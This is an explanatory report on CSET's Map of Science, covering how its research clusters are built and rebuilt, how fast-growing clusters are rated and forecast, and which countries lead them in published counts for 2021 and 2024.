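# Which countries lead fast-growing research clusters in CSET's Map of Science

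## The Map of Science and how it sorts papers into clusters

The Map of Science is a free online tool that sorts hundreds of millions of research papers into small groups called research clusters. It shows each cluster's size, growth and subjects, and the countries that publish most in it. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organization at Georgetown University, built the Map as part of its work on the security implications of new technologies. According to CSET (2023), the Map went public in October 2021, and the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a CSET project that produces open datasets and tools, has maintained it. In October 2026, ETO's *Map of Science* held over 91,000 clusters.

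A research cluster is a group of papers, usually several hundred, with closer links to one another than to papers outside the group. *Comparing the United States’ and China’s Leading Roles* (Toney and Flagg, 2021) shows that counting leadership by cluster gives a different result from counting it by broad field. It divides the same body of papers in three ways and counts the parts in which each country has the most papers. Among 25 large regions of research, China led 14 and the United States 11. Among 250 districts, China led 127, the United States 122 and India one. Among 126,915 clusters, the United States led 46,837, China 36,125 and all other countries together 42,526. Other countries thus led a third of the clusters but almost none of the larger groups, and the United States moved ahead of China. Counting by cluster is meant to show in how many distinct lines of research, and in how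 many of the fast-growing ones, a country publishes more than any other. Because each cluster counts once, whatever its size, the result measures the breadth of a country's lead rather than its volume of papers.

### The 2021 construction

*AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth* (Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues, 2021) describes the method behind the first version of the map. The team began with four databases. Dimensions and Web of Science are commercial indexes of scholarly literature. Microsoft Academic Graph was a very large index that Microsoft built automatically. The China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI) is the main database of Chinese journals, and CSET's copy covered 2005 onward. Together the four held 382.8 million records, many of them duplicates.

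To remove duplicates, the team compared records on six features: title, abstract, year, authors' surnames, citations and DOI (the permanent identifier that publishers give a paper). It treated two records as the same paper if they shared at least three features. A second pass compared the combined text of title and abstract for records from the same year, and caught pairs with only small differences. This left 237.6 million unique documents. The team dropped more than half of them because they had no observable references or citations and so couldn't be placed in a citation network. Of the remaining 108.9 million articles, the first round of clustering used only the 54.7 million that had at least one reference and at least one citation.

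CNKI came without a record of which paper cites which, so the team built one by matching the reference lists in the full text of CNKI articles to titles in all four databases. They matched about half of the non-Chinese references, compared with a match rate of about 75 percent for Web of Science.

The resulting network had about 1.4 billion links. Each link is a direct citation, one paper citing another, whereas some other maps of science use bibliographic coupling, which links papers that cite the same earlier work. The team then ran the Leiden algorithm, a standard method for finding groups in a network. It aims for a high score on modularity, which is the density of links inside the groups minus the density expected if papers fell into groups at random. In outline, the algorithm starts with every paper on its own and moves papers into neighbouring groups when the move raises the score.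 It splits groups whose parts are poorly connected, then treats each group as a single point and repeats the process until no move raises the score. Nobody gives the algorithm a list of topics, so a cluster about soft robotics forms because people who work on soft robots cite each other.

The resolution setting controls how finely papers are grouped. Rahkovsky and colleagues tried 20 values and kept the one whose average cluster size came closest to their target of several hundred papers. The total number of clusters, and so the number a country could lead, depends partly on the target CSET chose.

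The 54.7 million papers in the network at first formed about 224,000 preliminary clusters, which ranged from two papers to more than 20,000 and averaged about 244. (The published average of 468 matches the final total of papers divided by 224,000.) The team dissolved every cluster with fewer than 50 papers, because these were noisy and changed from run to run, and 126,915 clusters remained. Next they turned to the papers that had no cluster. Some came from the dissolved clusters, some had references or citations but not both, and some had entered the databases only between June and October 2020. The team tried to assign each one to the cluster with which it shared the most citation links. A first pass placed 41 million papers and a second pass another 9 million. The team left out about 4 million whose links were too weak to use. The finished map held 104.9 million papers, or roughly 830 per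 cluster.

Nearly half of the papers on the finished map were added after the clusters had been formed, so they did not affect the cluster boundaries. This share was higher for some languages than for others. About 94 percent of the papers in the initial network had an English title. Of the 11.4 million clustered papers with a Chinese title, only 4.0 million were in that network. The other 7.4 million were added later to clusters formed mostly from English-language papers.

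### How stable the clusters are

The Leiden algorithm involves chance, so two runs on the same data can give different clusters. Rahkovsky and colleagues tested for this with ten randomly seeded clusterings over the periods 2005–2014, 2005–2015 and 2005–2016. Modularity averaged 0.183, with a standard deviation of only 0.0018. They also used review articles as a check, reasoning that a review usually covers one coherent topic. For 1.6 million articles with 100 to 1,000 references, they measured the share of references that fell in the same cluster as the article itself. This share averaged 0.243, with a standard deviation of 0.0025.

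These figures are steady, but they score the map as a whole, so two runs could reach the same modularity and still put many papers in different clusters. The same article gives some evidence that this happens in AI. When the team tested their growth forecast on past data, its accuracy for AI clusters varied widely between runs, and they traced most of the variation to changes in which papers those clusters contained. The clusters are also narrow. In the review check, about three quarters of a typical review's references fell outside the review's own cluster. Rahkovsky and colleagues warn that what a person would consider a single subject, such as the control of autonomous ground vehicles, may be spread over several clusters. A country that is strong in such a subject can therefore lead several clusters.

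ETO has since changed the procedure to address the problem more directly. According to ETO's *Documentation* for the cluster dataset, it now runs the algorithm five times with different random seeds and discards any link whose two papers land in the same cluster in fewer than three of the runs. It then clusters again using the remaining links. With this process, fewer than 1 percent of articles, on average, switch clusters from one run to the next. This is a better test than the 2021 one because it tracks individual papers. But some of the stability comes from discarding the unstable links beforehand, and stability does not establish that the clusters match what a specialist would call a topic.

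### The 2023 and 2025 versions

CSET has rebuilt the Map twice since its launch. The first rebuild, in late 2023, replaced most of the source databases. ETO's *Introducing latest Map of Science enhancements* lists OpenAlex (an open index that incorporated most of Microsoft Academic Graph's data), Semantic Scholar, The Lens, Web of Science, arXiv and Papers With Code as sources. CNKI was no longer included. This version had far fewer clusters than the Map had in 2021. ETO's *Red-hot topics in AI research*, which used this version, counts nearly 86,000.

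The second rebuild, released in December 2025, changed how the map links papers. ETO's *Big changes to the Map of Science* explains that using citations alone had sometimes produced clusters with wildly different themes because one paper happened to cite another. The new method adds a second network based on text. A language model trained on many languages turns each title and abstract into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar numbers, and the method links papers with similar texts even if neither cites the other. ETO combined this network with the citation network and ran the Leiden algorithm on the result, which produced nearly 92,000 clusters.

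Only older papers determine the cluster boundaries. To be included in the clustering, a paper must be more than 1,000 days old and have at least one reference and one citation, or be more than four years old and have at least ten references. ETO then assigns newer papers to existing clusters, roughly monthly, without creating new ones. A paper from 2024 or 2025 could therefore add to a cluster's growth in the current version but could not help form a cluster. This hardly matters in a slow field, but in AI, a line of work that started in 2024 shows up as growth in whichever older cluster it cites most, and the country that leads that cluster may not lead the new work. Rahkovsky and colleagues noted a similar problem in 2021: a structure recomputed every three to five years may miss an area that grows rapidly within one to three.

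ETO tells users that the December 2025 clusters do not correspond one-to-one with the earlier ones and should be treated as new, separate entities. This is because each rebuild starts from scratch with a different body of papers, and the 2025 rebuild also used a different kind of link between them. An old cluster may have split, merged with a neighbour or scattered, and no table matches old clusters to new ones.

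This seriously limits the study of trends. If China led 28 percent of clusters in one version and 35 percent in a later one, Chinese research may have grown, but the change of databases, the new definition of a link and the different number of clusters could each have affected the figure too. Toney and Flagg's comparison of regions, districts and clusters shows that the number of clusters could plausibly matter, because a coarser division favours the largest producers. Measuring a trend reliably requires keeping one clustering fixed and counting its papers by year of publication. The Map's interface does not offer this. It shows which clusters have grown, but ETO's *Documentation* for the tool describes it as a snapshot, in which users cannot follow how the participants in a research area have changed.

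The changes in 2026 have been smaller, and none of them altered the clusters. In April ETO gave every cluster a title and a one-sentence summary, which a language model writes from the cluster's keywords, fields and most central papers. In July, according to the *Documentation* for the new dataset, ETO made the cluster data available for download, including country information, so outsiders can now run their own counts. CSET has also launched a larger effort, Project ATLAS, with funding from Google.org. CSET's *Project Atlas* describes it as a way to improve and build on the Map, rather than replace it, with new methods for summarizing research and predicting growth. One planned product, a companion Map of Patents, has already appeared.

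### Chinese-language papers and missing countries

The loss of CNKI affects any count that compares China with other countries. Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal ‘damages knowledge’* (2023) reported that CNKI, which by one estimate holds more than 90 percent of the scholarly publications that appear in China, cut off foreign universities from some of its resources on 1 April 2023, apparently on the orders of the security services. ETO's *Documentation* for a sister tool, the Research Almanac, also attributes that tool's difficulty in getting Chinese-language data to Chinese policies. ETO's *Documentation* for the Merged Academic Corpus, the pooled database behind the Map, now warns that many Chinese publications are available only in China-based journals that its sources do not include.

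OpenAlex does not fill the gap. In *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex*, Zheng, Miao and colleagues (2025) examined a June 2024 copy of the index, in which China's output rose to the American level by 2011 and then fell steeply until 2016. Papers from CNKI caused this pattern, which disappeared once the team removed them. They made up some 60 to 70 percent of the Chinese papers that OpenAlex labels as English between 2003 and 2011, but almost none by 2016. The label was usually wrong, since 99 percent of a random sample of these CNKI papers were in Chinese. From 2016 onward, OpenAlex's figures for China's English-language output nearly match those of Web of Science and Scopus, the two main commercial indexes.

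The Map therefore probably undercounts China, mainly by missing work that Chinese researchers publish in Chinese. In a mixed cluster, China has fewer papers to compare with those of the United States or Europe and may lose its lead. Because clusters often form around a shared language, some clusters made up largely of Chinese-language papers, which China would lead almost by definition, are probably missing. Nobody can measure the effect without the missing papers, but it is probably small in subjects where Chinese scientists publish mostly in English and larger in applied fields that rely on domestic journals. China is still a very large presence in the data, and ETO counted over 16 million papers with a Chinese affiliation after the loss of CNKI. The loss also biases comparisons across versions of the Map in a known direction, since the missing journals could explain a fall in China's share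 after 2021 but not a rise.

Even the 2021 version covered Chinese-language work only in part. *Creating a Map of Science and Measuring the Role of AI* estimated at the time that CSET's database held roughly 90 percent of the world's scientific literature, but the map's clusters left out many of those papers. They included about a third of the 33.5 million unique documents with a Chinese title, compared with well over half of those with an English title, because so many of the Chinese ones had no citation links that the team could observe.

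A second gap affects every country. Of the 104.9 million clustered papers in 2021, 40.6 million (39 percent) had no country attached, which Rahkovsky and colleagues attribute to incomplete processing of author addresses. These papers count toward a cluster's size but not toward any country's total. Most of them were added after the initial network was built. About 61 percent of the later papers lacked a country, compared with 18 percent of those in the initial network. If the gaps fell evenly on all countries, they would seldom change which one leads. The team tried to correct the most obvious imbalance by assuming that Chinese-language articles from CNKI had Chinese authors, but this added a country to only about 2 percent of articles.

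More recent evidence suggests that the gaps affect some countries more than others. Zheng and colleagues cite an earlier study of OpenAlex in which more than 60 percent of articles lacked institution data, leaving Chinese institutions notably under-represented. CSET now uses its own software to identify organizations and their countries, which should recover some of these papers, but 28 percent of the distinct organizations in its corpus still have no country. When two countries are only a few papers apart in a cluster, the missing data is enough to change which one appears to lead.

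## How a cluster is classed as fast-growing and assigned a leading country

To count the fast-growing clusters each country leads, an analyst needs to know which clusters are growing fast and which country has the most papers in each. CSET has two measures of growth. The growth rating ranks clusters against each other by their growth over the past three years, while the extreme growth forecast is a yes-or-no prediction of extreme growth over the next three. The two measures identify very different sets of clusters, so a country's share of "fast-growing" clusters means little unless the measure is stated.

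### Growth over the past three years

The growth rating is a percentile, so it gives a cluster's rank but not its rate of growth. According to ETO's *Documentation* for the Map, a cluster with a rating of 90 grew faster than 90 percent of other clusters over the past three years. About a tenth of all clusters, or roughly 9,000 in the current version, therefore rate 90 or higher, whether science as a whole is speeding up or slowing down.

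ETO describes the rating slightly differently in its blog post on red-hot AI topics, where a rating of 90 means that a cluster has a higher proportion of recently published articles than 90 percent of clusters. The two descriptions will often give the same result, but not always. For example, if a cluster began four years ago and has had 50 new papers every year since, three quarters of its papers are from the past three years. That is a very high proportion, but the cluster's output has not grown. Neither description includes a formula, so a user can't tell how the Map would rate such a cluster.

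ETO also advises caution with data from the last one or two years, because sources take time to add new papers. Those years make up as much as two thirds of the period the rating covers. Clusters whose papers appear mainly in slowly indexed journals will therefore seem to grow more slowly than they do, though the ranking would not change if the delay were the same for every cluster.

In 2021 CSET instead tried a fixed threshold for past growth, an average of at least 8 percent a year over three years. It found that 50,076 clusters, or 39 percent of the map, met the threshold, while the forecast flagged only 4,187. Among clusters with more than 10 percent AI-related papers, 4,124 had grown that fast in the past and 597 had a positive forecast. The fixed threshold is not very selective, perhaps partly because the output of small clusters varies a lot from year to year. A cluster that publishes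 10, 5, 10 and 10 papers in successive years has not grown, but its yearly growth rates (−50, +100 and 0 percent) average nearly 17 percent.

### The forecast formula

The forecast is based on a method from *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research* (Klavans, Boyack and Murdick, 2020), which measures growth in a cluster's share of the world's papers and sets the threshold at 8 percent a year. World output grows by about 2 percent a year, so a cluster that meets the threshold publishes about 10 percent more papers each year. The 10 percent figure comes from business portfolio analysis, which has long used it to separate promising markets from mature ones. Rahkovsky and colleagues kept the share-based definition for the Map in 2021. ETO's *Documentation* gives the threshold as 8 percent annual growth without mentioning share, which makes it look lower than it is.

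Klavans and colleagues measure growth from the year the cluster's share peaked, not from the year of the forecast, so regaining an earlier loss doesn't count as growth. In one of their examples, a cluster's share fell for two years and then recovered. It grew by 14.8 percent a year over the three years after the forecast, but by only 6.3 percent a year since its peak, so it did not qualify as surging.

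The 2021 formula predicts such growth from four inputs:

| Input | How CSET measured it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Paper vitality | The average of 1/(age + 1) over the cluster's papers, with age in years | 0.473 |
| Growth stage | 1/(1 + years since the cluster's share of world output peaked) | 0.292 |
| Top sources | The logarithm of the number of papers in 250 highly cited journals and conferences | 0.113 |
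| Citation vitality | The average of 1/(age + 1) over the citations that the papers have received, raised to the power 1/4 | 0.1 |

Paper vitality, which has the largest weight, measures how young a cluster's papers are. For example, if a cluster had two papers from this year, one from last year and one from three years ago, their values would be 1, 1, 1/2 and 1/4, which average 0.69. A cluster with papers aged three, four, seven and nine years would average 0.17.

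The four inputs have different scales, so the team standardized each one by subtracting the average for all clusters and dividing by the standard deviation. Multiplying each standardized value by its weight and adding the four results gives the cluster's score. If paper vitality averaged 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.125 (also invented figures), the younger cluster would be 3.5 standard deviations above the average. With a weight of 0.473, that would add about 1.66 points to its score, while the older cluster would lose about 0.3 points. The score is used to rank clusters. Rahkovsky and colleagues call it a probability, although it can be negative or greater than one.

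Growth stage has the second-largest weight, and good evidence supports including it. Klavans and colleagues looked at clusters with at least 20 papers in the forecast year. Of those at their peak that year, 18 percent went on to exceptional growth in one of the study's two maps and 23 percent in the other. The share was 7 to 8 percent for clusters one year past their peak and below half a percent for those four years past it.

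CSET took the weights from Klavans and colleagues, who had derived them from Scopus, Elsevier's index of scholarly literature, by testing ten indicators and keeping the four that improved the prediction most. The weight of 0.1 was originally for a measure of whether a cluster's new papers had begun to cite more recent work, but CSET applied it to how recent the citations to a cluster are. Because this is the smallest weight, the difference probably moved few clusters far in the ranking.

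Only clusters with at least 20 papers in the past 12 months get a forecast, because a few extra papers can look like a surge in a smaller cluster. A cluster with five papers a year, for example, would need only seven a year to pass the growth threshold three years later. In 2021 this rule left 55,975 clusters, fewer than half of the total. Rahkovsky and colleagues ranked them by score and flagged the top 2,000, or 3.6 percent, a cut-off they matched to expected growth of 8 percent a year. CSET's other count from the same year includes 4,187 flagged clusters, evidently because it was based on a different cut-off. The formula flagged 161, or 27 percent, of the 600 AI clusters, defined as those in which more than half of the papers concerned AI.

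### How accurate the forecast was

To test the formula, Rahkovsky and colleagues calculated the forecasts it would have made in 2014, 2015 and 2016 and compared each with what happened over the following three years. They scored the results with the critical success index, which divides the hits by the sum of hits, false alarms and misses. The index leaves out clusters that the formula correctly left unflagged, because there are so many that including them would make almost any forecast look good. The average score was 0.17 for all clusters, with little variation between different clusterings of the same papers. For AI clusters, whose membership was less stable, the average was 0.19, but scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.43.

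If the formula flags 2,000 clusters and 2,000 clusters actually surge, an index of 0.17 means about 580 hits, 1,420 false alarms and 1,420 misses (580 divided by 3,420 is 0.17). About 29 percent of the flagged clusters would surge. Picking 2,000 of the 55,975 eligible clusters at random would give only about 70 hits, so the formula does better than chance, though most of its positive forecasts are wrong.

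Klavans and colleagues had aimed for 0.25, a benchmark that an earlier US intelligence research program had borrowed from weather forecasting. By their account, good three-day forecasts of major storms are right one time in three and miss half of the storms that occur, which gives a score of 0.25. On Scopus data, their method reached the benchmark in six of nine broad fields, and computing was among the strongest. The test favored the method, however, because they set the number of flagged clusters at one and a half times the number that actually surged, which nobody could know in advance. Rahkovsky and colleagues attribute CSET's lower scores to sparser citation links, because its four merged databases are less well integrated than a single curated index.

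The formula did worse in use than in the backtests. ETO's *Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science* (2026) puts its precision, the share of flagged clusters that went on to surge, at about 10 percent. The critical success index can't exceed the precision, because it divides the same hits by a larger number, so it was at most about 0.10, well below the 0.17 in the backtests. The rebuilding of the clusters and the pandemic's effect on publishing may both have contributed. A country that led many of the flagged clusters therefore led in young, active research, but most of those clusters probably did not go on to surge.

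### Whether later models do better

Work outside the Map suggests better forecasts are possible. In *Data for "An Improved Practical Approach to Forecasting Exceptional Growth in Research"*, Boyack and Klavans (2022) assembled 81 indicators for 20,747 clusters to find which combination best predicts growth. Murdick and Klavans (2026) report in *Keeping Pace with the Frontier* that this later work met the earlier program's accuracy benchmarks in most fields, and that most of the gain came from better clusters rather than better indicators.

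ETO replaced the Map's formula in 2026 with a neural network that uses 141 features of each cluster, including its age, its publication history and the number of countries that collaborate in it. ETO reports "huge gains in predictive power" over the older type of model. But its test was easier than a real forecast, because ETO trained the network on 80 percent of clusters and tested it on the other 20 percent over the same forecast years, 2015 to 2022. The cluster boundaries also date from 2025, so the make-up of a cluster in 2016 depends partly on later papers and citations. Klavans and colleagues warned about this kind of leakage and put more trust in forecasts made after the clusters had been fixed. The network's current forecasts cover 2026 to 2028, so they can't be fully checked until 2029. ETO's *Documentation* for the Map still describes the old four-input formula.

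Murdick, who started the Map of Science effort, now works with Klavans on a 2026 model that estimates how many citations a cluster's papers will receive. It explains 67 to 73 percent of the variation between clusters, but that figure can't be compared with a critical success index. A cluster whose papers attract many citations also isn't necessarily growing.

### How a cluster gets its leading country

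For each cluster, ETO looks at the countries of the institutions listed by authors on papers from the past five years, where known. The country that appears on the most papers leads, even if that is far fewer than half of them.

The Map's interface uses "leading country" more loosely. It lists three for each cluster, and ETO's "Leading country" filter returns every cluster in which the chosen country is among the top three. Filtering for the United States therefore also returns clusters in which it ranks third, and adding up the results for all countries would count most clusters three times. A strict count of leaders has to use first place only. Klavans and colleagues used a different rule, naming the institution with the most papers and its country. Their 2018 AI forecasts listed Spain as the leader in hate speech detection research because the Polytechnic University of Valencia had published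 more on it than any other institution.

The growth rating also covers a shorter period than leadership, three years rather than five, so a country that published heavily at the start of the five years can still lead a cluster whose recent growth came from other countries.

The Map uses whole counting, in which a paper with authors in two countries counts as one full paper for each. Rahkovsky and colleagues applied the same rule to a single author with posts in two countries. Murdick and Klavans also use whole counting and consider it appropriate because frontier research is so collaborative. This method suits measuring how many papers a country took part in. Fractional counting, which divides each paper among its countries so that the shares add up to one, suits measuring how much of the total a country produced. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications,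 2000-2025* (2025) uses fractional counting to avoid crediting joint papers twice.

The choice can change the leader. Suppose a cluster has 100 papers. Chinese institutions wrote 30 alone, American institutions wrote 18 alone and 18 with German institutions, and German and French institutions wrote 10 together. Of the remaining 24, Italian institutions alone wrote 12, French institutions alone wrote 8, and German institutions alone wrote 4. The last column of the table treats the European Union as one bloc.

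| Counting method | United States | China | Germany | France | Italy | EU as one bloc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | 36 | 30 | 32 | 18 | 12 | 52 |
| Fractional | 27 | 30 | 18 | 13 | 12 | 43 |

When each country is counted separately, the United States leads under whole counting and China leads under fractional counting. Fractional counting leaves China's total at 30 because none of its papers have foreign co-authors, but it gives the United States only half credit for each paper shared with Germany. When the EU is counted as one bloc, it leads under both methods. Whole counting favours countries that collaborate often, and treating the EU as a bloc favours Europe, whose research is spread over many mid-sized countries.

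Real clusters can be just as close. Rahkovsky and colleagues, who treat the EU as a bloc, give it 28 percent of the papers in a cluster on hate speech detection and give the United States 27 percent. Counted separately, every EU country was almost certainly behind the United States, because matching it would have required a part in nearly every EU paper. In a cluster on interpretable machine learning, the EU and the United States each had 32 percent.

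The Map's fields and the cluster dataset that ETO released in July 2026 list individual countries, so an EU figure has to be calculated. Adding up the member states' totals would count a paper by German and French authors twice. In the invented cluster, the three EU countries add up to 62, but only 52 papers have an EU author. An exact figure requires the list of countries for each paper. Without it, an analyst knows only that the EU total lies between the largest member's count and the sum of all of them, here between 32 and 62. The Map also shows how many papers each pair of countries wrote together, which could narrow the range, but those figures cover ten years, while the leadership figures cover five.

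## Which countries lead: the published counts

CSET does not appear to have published a 2025 or 2026 count of the fast-growing clusters led by China, the United States and the European Union. The newest figure is from May 2024 and covers AI. CSET told the news outlet Axios that China was ahead of the United States in more than half of AI's "hottest fields". For science as a whole, the available count is from 2021 and covers all clusters, not just the growing ones. ETO's 2026 posts describe the countries active in small sets of clusters but don't count leaders, and Murdick and Klavans's 2026 model deals with expected citations rather than growth.

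### All clusters in 2021

In Toney and Flagg's count, the United States led 37 percent of clusters, China 28 percent and 135 other countries together 34 percent. Another 1,427 clusters had no leading country.

The count includes EU members among the 135 but has no figure for the EU as a whole. Adding up the clusters that members led would miss those where the EU led as a bloc but each member separately came behind the United States or China. There were probably many of these, since Rahkovsky and colleagues found 20.5 million papers with an EU affiliation on the same map, compared with 19.2 million for the United States and 10.6 million for China.

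China moves ahead once the clusters are merged into larger groups, by 127 districts to 122 (India leads in one) and by 14 regions to 11. Toney and Flagg based these groups on the layout of the map, which places clusters with strong citation links close together. An algorithm joined neighbouring clusters into regions, and each region has ten districts.

Almost no other country leads a merged region because merging adds up papers and ignores which country led each cluster. Suppose a region has ten clusters of 100 papers, and the United States has 20 papers in each. Germany, Japan, India and Brazil each have 30 papers in each of two clusters, a different two for each country, and five in each of the other eight. Many small producers share the rest. The four countries lead eight clusters and the United States leads two. But in the merged region the United States has 200 papers and each of the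 four has 100, so the United States leads with a fifth of the papers.

The leader's share of papers was similarly low in the real regions. Toney and Flagg put it at 17 to 32 percent in the American regions and 19 to 30 percent in the Chinese ones. (In a note, they define these figures as the share of clusters the country leads, but that is hard to reconcile with an American lead in 37 percent of all clusters.) They do not explain why merging helps China more than the United States. Perhaps China led its clusters by wider margins, which would give it a larger total than a country with more but narrower leads.

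The regions China led were mostly in the natural sciences, engineering and computing, while those the United States led were in medicine and social science. The United States led the fastest-growing region, which included COVID-19 research, so some of its growth was probably temporary. China led the next fastest, which covered chemical engineering, composite materials and nanotechnology.

In one computer science region, the United States and China each led five districts. The American-led districts focused strongly on combinatorics, discrete mathematics and software engineering, and the Chinese-led ones on natural language processing, speech recognition and data mining. China had its highest shares, 28 and 21 percent, in the two fastest-growing districts.

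Toney and Flagg left counting the leaders of fast-growing clusters to later work. Such a count would probably favor China more if it used forecast growth rather than past growth. CSET found in 2021 that computer science and materials science made up a larger share of the clusters with a positive growth forecast than of those that had already grown by 8 percent a year, while medicine and social science made up a smaller share.

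A more recent count from outside CSET, covering all of science, found the opposite. *Research Fronts 2025*, by the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the data company Clarivate, identified the hottest and emerging specialties and ranked the United States first in over half of them and China second. These "research fronts" are not the Map's clusters, so the result can't be used to update the 2021 figures.

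### AI clusters with a positive forecast in 2021

For AI, Rahkovsky and colleagues published national totals for the 161 clusters that their formula predicted would surge between May 2020 and May 2023. These clusters contained 344,022 papers. The totals cover young and active research, but much of it may not have surged, because most such forecasts turn out to be wrong. The last column of the table shows each total divided by 344,022.

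| | Papers in all 600 AI clusters | Papers in the 161 flagged clusters | Flagged share of the country's or bloc's AI papers | Share of all papers in flagged clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 355,068 | 127,378 | 35.8% | 37% |
| United States | 183,355 | 72,259 | 39.4% | 21% |
| European Union | 187,624 | 53,867 | 28.7% | 16% |
| Japan | 40,430 | 11,132 | 27.5% | 3% |

In the clusters that the formula flagged as likely to grow rapidly, China had 76 percent more papers than the United States. Its lead was somewhat larger in the other 439 clusters, where it had about twice as many. The EU had slightly more AI papers than the United States overall, but a quarter fewer in the flagged clusters.

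In the article's text, Rahkovsky and colleagues give China's share of the flagged clusters as 48.6 percent rather than 37. They don't state the denominator, but 127,378 papers would be 48.6 percent of about 262,000. They most likely left out papers with no known country, which would have to be about a quarter of the total. Dividing by the sum of the table's four rows gives 48.1 percent, but that sum counts joint papers more than once and omits every other country. China ranks first with either denominator. The 37 percent figure is probably too low, because some of the papers without a known country must be Chinese. The 48.6 percent figure is accurate only if those papers are divided among countries like the rest.

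These are shares of papers, so they do not show how many of the 161 clusters each country led. Rahkovsky and colleagues give national shares for only 20 clusters, the top five in each of four categories. By those shares, China led nine, the United States led eight, the EU led two, and the United States and the EU tied in one.

| Category | China | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
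| General AI | Decisions that weigh several attributes | Overparameterized neural networks (those with more adjustable values than they need to fit their data); bias and fairness; actor-critic models (a way of learning by trial and error) | None alone; tied with the United States on interpretable machine learning |
| Computer vision | Deep learning with generative adversarial networks, which produce images; object detection; 3D object classification; depth estimation | Adversarial neural networks | None |
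| Natural language processing | Text completion; neural conversation models | Natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another); cross-lingual word embeddings | Hate speech detection |
| Robotics | Soft robotics; visual odometry (tracking a robot's movement from camera images) | Imitation learning; autonomous driving | Gaussian processes (a statistical method of prediction) |

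Few of these leads were large. One country produced more than half of the papers in only three clusters. China produced 58 percent in object detection and 56 percent in multiple-attribute decisions, and the United States produced 55 percent in overparameterized networks. In five of the 20 clusters, including the tie, the top two countries were within three percentage points of each other. For example, China led soft robotics by 24 percent to 23 percent, and the United States led autonomous driving by 27 percent to 24 percent.

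The nine-to-eight result also depends on treating the EU as a bloc. If its members were counted separately, the United States would probably lead both of the EU's clusters and the tied one, giving it 11 to China's nine. The Gaussian processes cluster is the least certain of these, because the four listed producers account for at most 58 percent of its papers and a country outside the table could be ahead.

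The choice of 20 clusters, by contrast, probably makes China's lead look smaller than a count of all 161 would. The list takes five clusters from each category, so computer vision makes up a quarter of it. Rahkovsky and colleagues classify about half of the flagged AI clusters as computer vision, and China led four of the five listed in that category.

### The 2024 finding on AI's hottest fields

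On 3 May 2024, Axios' *AI+*, a technology newsletter, reported that China was producing more research than the United States in "more than half of AI's hottest fields". The United States was still ahead in natural language processing, where Google and Microsoft were the top organizations. China produced the most papers on computer vision, and Tsinghua University was the top organization in that field. India led research on detecting plant diseases with AI, and three Indian institutions were among the leading producers.

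Axios did not say how many fields there were or how CSET chose them, but they are very probably the clusters in ETO's post on red-hot AI topics. ETO started with nearly 86,000 clusters and kept the 39 that had a growth rating of at least 90 and at least 2,000 new articles in five years. Of those 39, 21 were related to AI. One of the 21 was about diagnosing plant diseases, an unusual subject that is unlikely to appear in both the Axios report and ETO's post by chance.

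ETO's companion post, *The state of global AI research*, gives the same growth figures as Axios for 2017 to 2022: 121 percent for computer vision, 104 percent for natural language processing, 54 percent for robotics and 315 percent for AI safety. It counts 20 top AI clusters, while the first post uses both 20 and 21, but "more than half" means at least 11 clusters either way. Neither post lists each cluster's leading country, so outsiders cannot check the result cluster by cluster.

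It is also unclear whether the finding counts only clusters where China ranks first or all those where it ranks ahead of the United States. In the second case, a cluster led by India, with China in second place, could count toward China's total. CSET's *Inside the AI research boom* (2024), a short notice about the Axios article, describes China as having "surpassed" the United States, which implies a change over time, but neither the notice nor Axios gives an earlier count of the same fields. The 2021 figures can't serve as one because CSET selected those clusters by a growth forecast, whereas it probably chose the 2024 fields by their growth rating, and it had rebuilt the clusters in between.

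About 8,600 clusters would have had a growth rating of 90 or more, but the minimum of 2,000 articles removed more than 99 percent of them. The counts depend heavily on such minimums. ETO's *Hot topics in chip design and fabrication research* used a minimum rating of 75 and 1,000 articles and found 517 clusters in the same version of the Map, 13 times as many. A high minimum size probably favours the largest producers, as merging clusters does, because a small country can more easily lead a cluster of 200 papers than one of 2,000. The 2024 result therefore applies to a few very large AI topics and not to fast-growing AI research in general.

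China leads most of these clusters, but a country needs only the most papers in a cluster to lead it, which can be far less than half. ETO found that 25 percent of AI articles from 2017 to 2022 had Chinese authors, 18 percent had American authors and 17 percent had European authors. A seven-point advantage can put one country ahead in most topics if it is spread across many of them. Europe's share was close to that of the United States, but the Axios comparison does not include Europe as a bloc. The data also left out work published only in Chinese, so China's position was probably somewhat stronger than reported.

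### Smaller sets of clusters

ETO has also compared countries in a few narrower subjects. For trustworthy AI, it used a set of clusters from *Who Cares About Trust?* (Toney and Probasco, 2023). Toney and Probasco searched AI papers from 2010 to 2021 for 13 terms from a US government framework for managing AI risk, such as fairness, privacy and safety. They found 322,209 papers, or 14 percent of all AI papers in CSET's database, and selected the 18 clusters in which these papers made up at least a quarter of the total.

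Growth was not a criterion for selecting the clusters, although ETO calls them fast-growing. Toney and Probasco single out three for their rapid growth from about 2017: attacks that fool AI models with altered inputs, explainable AI, and federated learning, which trains a shared model without pooling the participants' data.

In ETO's *Exploring trustworthy AI research with the Map of Science, part 2*, the United States and China lead across the 18 clusters. At least one European country, including the United Kingdom, is among the top three in 13 of them. ETO concludes that Europe as a whole belongs in the top group with the United States and China. But a top-three place is much easier to get than first place, especially for a region with many countries. The United States seems stronger in the narrower field of AI safety. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a CSET brief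 on clusters with more than 15,000 papers found that US researchers led work on robustness, interpretability and reward learning (making a system's behaviour match its designer's intentions).

The competition is closer in clusters that combine AI and biology. ETO's *Hot research topics in AI and biology* identified 15 clusters that were relevant to both subjects, had a growth rating of at least 75 and had at least 500 new articles in five years. Batalis, in *Federal funding underpins American research across 'hot' AI + bio research clusters*, found the United States and China "neck and neck" in total papers across these clusters, with India close behind. That total does not show how many clusters each country led, and a single large cluster can affect it considerably. Two of the 15 clusters concern plant diseases, the subject in which Axios reported that India leads, which may partly explain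 why India ranks so high.

ETO's 2026 posts use the current clusters. For *Hot topics in AI and bioinformatics*, ETO started with 1,449 bioinformatics clusters and kept the 110 in which at least a fifth of the papers related to AI. It then required 500 articles in five years and a growth rating of at least 80, which left 14 clusters. In those 14, most authors had Chinese or American affiliations, but ETO does not report which country had more.

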